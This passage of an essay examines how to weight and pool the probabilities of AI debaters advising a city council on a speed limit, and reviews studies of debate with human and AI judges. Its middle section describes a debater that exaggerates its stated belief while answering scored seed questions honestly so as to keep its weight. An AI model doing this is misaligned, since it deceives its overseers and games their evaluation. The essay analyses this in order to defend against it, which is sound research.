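| Busiest bus routes at least three minutes slower | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.245 |

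The council values 16 or fewer deaths at 5 points and counts 3 points against the new limit. Of those 3 points, 1.9 cover slower journeys, signs and enforcement. The other 1.1 is the expected value of keeping the old limit, under which the city has a 22 percent chance of 16 or fewer deaths (0.22 × 5 = 1.1). (A fuller calculation would value the bus delays separately and use their pooled probability.) If *p* is the probability of 16 or fewer deaths under the new limit, the new limit's expected net value is 5*p* − 3, which is positive when *p* is above 0.6.

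With equal weights, the limit is worth −0.25, so the council should reject it. With performance weights, it is worth +0.625, so the council should adopt it. The debaters' probabilities and the council's values are the same in both cases, so the recommendations differ only because of the weights.

The result therefore depends heavily on the 40 seeds and the scoring formula. A perfectly calibrated debater would score 0.14 or less about one time in seven, so the opponent may have been unlucky. If 13 of its claims at 0.7 and seven of its claims at 0.3 had come true, it would have scored 0.79 and taken half the weight, and the pooled probability would have been 0.55. The result also depends on how many surprises the seeds share, because shared surprises reduce the information they hold. If the 40 seeds hold as much information as 20 independent ones, the kind of correction Calleo proposes lowers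 the first debater's weight to 0.71 and the pooled probability to 0.65. If they hold only as much as ten, the pooled probability is barely above 0.6.

Other reasonable ways of using the same record give different answers.

| Method | Weight of the debater in favour | Probability of 16 or fewer deaths | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Log-score weights, as in Zheng and Zhang | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
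| Read the opponent's 0.3 as 0.45, then average | 0.50 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| Cooke's calibration weights | 0.85 | 0.725 | +0.625 |

The third method takes into account that nine of the 20 claims the opponent put at 0.3 came true. An analyst who chose among these methods after seeing the results could produce either decision, so the analyst has to choose before the debate. The council should also see the equal-weights figure next to the weighted one. If the two fall on opposite sides of 0.6, the evidence does not settle the question, given the council's own values.

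### If the debaters are copies, or one exaggerates

If the two debaters are copies of one model, they share a record, so each gets half the weight. The pooled probability then goes back to 0.55, and the council rejects the limit.

The two copies presumably share one belief, so the whole gap between 0.8 and 0.3 comes from the sides they were assigned. If the first exaggerates by 0.2, the shared belief is 0.6 and the opponent understates it by 0.3. At that probability, the council is indifferent. Averaging the two claims gives 0.55 because the exaggerations are unequal. The analyst could get closer to 0.6 by asking a third copy that has no side to defend.

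Exaggeration does more damage when the debaters are different models. Suppose the debater in favour believes the probability is 0.6 but says 0.8, and answers the seed questions honestly. It keeps its weight of 0.85, and the pooled probability is 0.725. If it had been honest about the target question too, the pooled probability would have been 0.555 and the council would have voted the other way. Because of its good record on the seed questions, each 0.1 it adds moves the pooled probability by 0.085 instead of 0.05.

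If the debater also adds 0.2 to its answer on every seed question, its calibration score drops to about 0.01 and the pooled probability falls below 0.4. This overcorrects, because the debater knows more than its opponent and the low weight discards most of that knowledge. Subtracting 0.2 from its answers would recover it. Weighting works better against ignorance than against a consistent bias, which a separate correction can remove. Neither method helps if the debater can tell the seed questions from the target questions.

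### What judges achieve without scores

Researchers have tested how well judges do when they have only the arguments. They usually compare the results with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that is right half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge gave a probability for each answer at every turn and decided when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continued the debate. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then a leading model, as the debater.

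In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject people already had opinions about. Their 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed fact-checked claims about the disease before and after three rounds of argument. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

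Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people and a more recent debater, Claude Opus 4.5 (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Each person judged one debate about a scientific or technological development. About half started with a false belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

| Study | Debaters | Right after consultancy | Right after debate | Calibration, consultancy and debate (lower is better) |
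|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74 percent | 84 percent | Calibration error 0.17 and 0.11 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80 percent | 78 percent | Calibration error 0.17 and 0.16 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0 percent (61.4 before) | 70.1 percent (63.2 before) | Brier score 0.335 and 0.231 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8 percent (51.3 before) | 57.6 percent (41.3 before) | |

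Debate beat consultancy in every row except the one with GPT-4 debaters, where the difference was not significant. The accuracy figures are not comparable between studies, because the questions and the judges' starting beliefs differ. A judge who guessed would be right half the time in every study, so the 57.6 percent in the newest one is a weak basis for a decision, though it is a real improvement on 41.3 percent.

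The judges' probabilities were less impressive than their verdicts. The Brier score of 0.231 is only a little better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50 percent. In the debates between people, the average score under the logarithmic rule was −0.89, while a judge who said 50 percent at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the average by at most about 0.14. A judge who always said 84 percent, and was right 84 percent of the time, would have scored −0.63 before the penalty. Confident mistakes probably account for much of the difference, since judges who gave 95 percent or more were right only 88 percent of the time.

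Still, a judge's confidence carries some information. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate were right 61.3 percent of the time overall, but 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. These high-confidence judgments were still overconfident, and they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

The judge therefore needs a record as well. In the fifth step the judge reads some seed debates without knowing which they are, and the analyst can score the judge's answers in the same way as the debaters'. Scoring might also expose a judge who is swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early anchor, judgments moved towards it by 8.6 percentage points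 on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

Private probabilities might have helped settle the science fiction debates, because both debaters had read the story and the one arguing for the wrong answer usually had good reason to doubt that answer.

### When the judge is a weaker model

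Results for AI judges are more mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the decrease was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. With three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong answers equally. With the other two pairs, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong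 ones and the judge checked what the critic said. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five pairs.

Further rebuttals had no measurable benefit in that study, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that they can help during training. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting the first debater answer its critic brought accuracy close to that of a standard judge judging debates without the extra speech. A city using debaters that are already trained could probably keep the exchanges short and use the judge's time for checking.

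### The nearest tests of scored debaters

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested Cooke's weights on debaters who argue before a judge. Zheng and Zhang's log-score weights are the most similar scoring method, but their models answered exam questions on their own.

In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each debating agent looks up similar past debates and estimates how often a peer was right when it gave similar answers. Peers with an estimate above 0.5 gain influence over the agent's next answer, and those below 0.5 lose it. This method weights peers by performance but does not test whether their stated probabilities were calibrated. The agents also cooperate, so none gains by winning.

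*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests calibration without a debate. Panels of language models estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, for example by filling in one missing entry in a table of success rates. Average calibration errors ranged from 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That is very good, but the models were given the other entries, and a council voting on a speed limit has no comparable table.

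Confidence is the most common substitute for a track record. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that weighting agents by confidence improves their answers on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right. That condition could easily fail when debaters exaggerate to win, and it can fail in cooperative debates too. When Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with Phi-4 on exam questions, raw confidence often did not show which model knew better. Accuracy was 80.1 percent with raw confidence and 83.5 percent with confidence corrected against known answers.

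Carro and colleagues applied the same idea to groups of human judges. After debate, votes weighted by confidence gave the right answer 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a plain majority. But weighted voting was also about three points more accurate before debate, so debate improved both methods by about the same amount.

### Who should see the scores, and when

A judge who knows from the start that one debater has 85 percent of the weight may stop reading carefully. Elasky and colleagues' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives a reason to expect this, at least of AI judges. In one of the pairs where debate did not help, the judge had checked the answer for itself in 82 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed when it heard only the proposer, but in 31 percent when a critic also spoke. It treated the critic as a witness whose testimony it had to summarize.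 In one case the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge rejected the objection by citing a special case that the program did not contain. A visible weight might have a similar effect, since the judge could use it to decide which debater to believe.

Showing the judge the pool first would also make the judge's opinion less useful to the council. Suppose the judge, after reading only the exchange about road deaths, would write 0.58. That is below the council's threshold, while the pool's 0.725 is above it, so the council would learn that the arguments and the track records support different decisions. If the judge sees the pool first and writes 0.7, that number would look like confirmation but would mostly repeat the pool's.

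A judge who knows that a debater is often wrong about buses can check its bus claims first, so hiding the scores altogether would waste information. A sensible compromise is to show the scores after the judge has written the second probability, then let the judge revise it and keep both the original and the revised number on file.

The debaters should not see the scores before they have given their final answers, because a debater that learns it has most of the weight has an incentive to exaggerate. The council should state its values before it sees any probability. Otherwise, a member who wants the limit and sees a pooled probability of 0.55 could raise the value of fewer deaths from 5 to 5.8, which is enough to make the limit worthwhile. The council may revise that value later, but residents should be able to see that it did so after learning the result.

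To test whether weights distract judges, the analyst could plant a checkable error in the higher-weighted debater's case, then randomly assign judges to see the weights before the debate, after it or never. If 80 percent catch the error without the weights and 60 percent catch it with them, about 80 judges in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. That is far fewer people than Carro and colleagues recruited.
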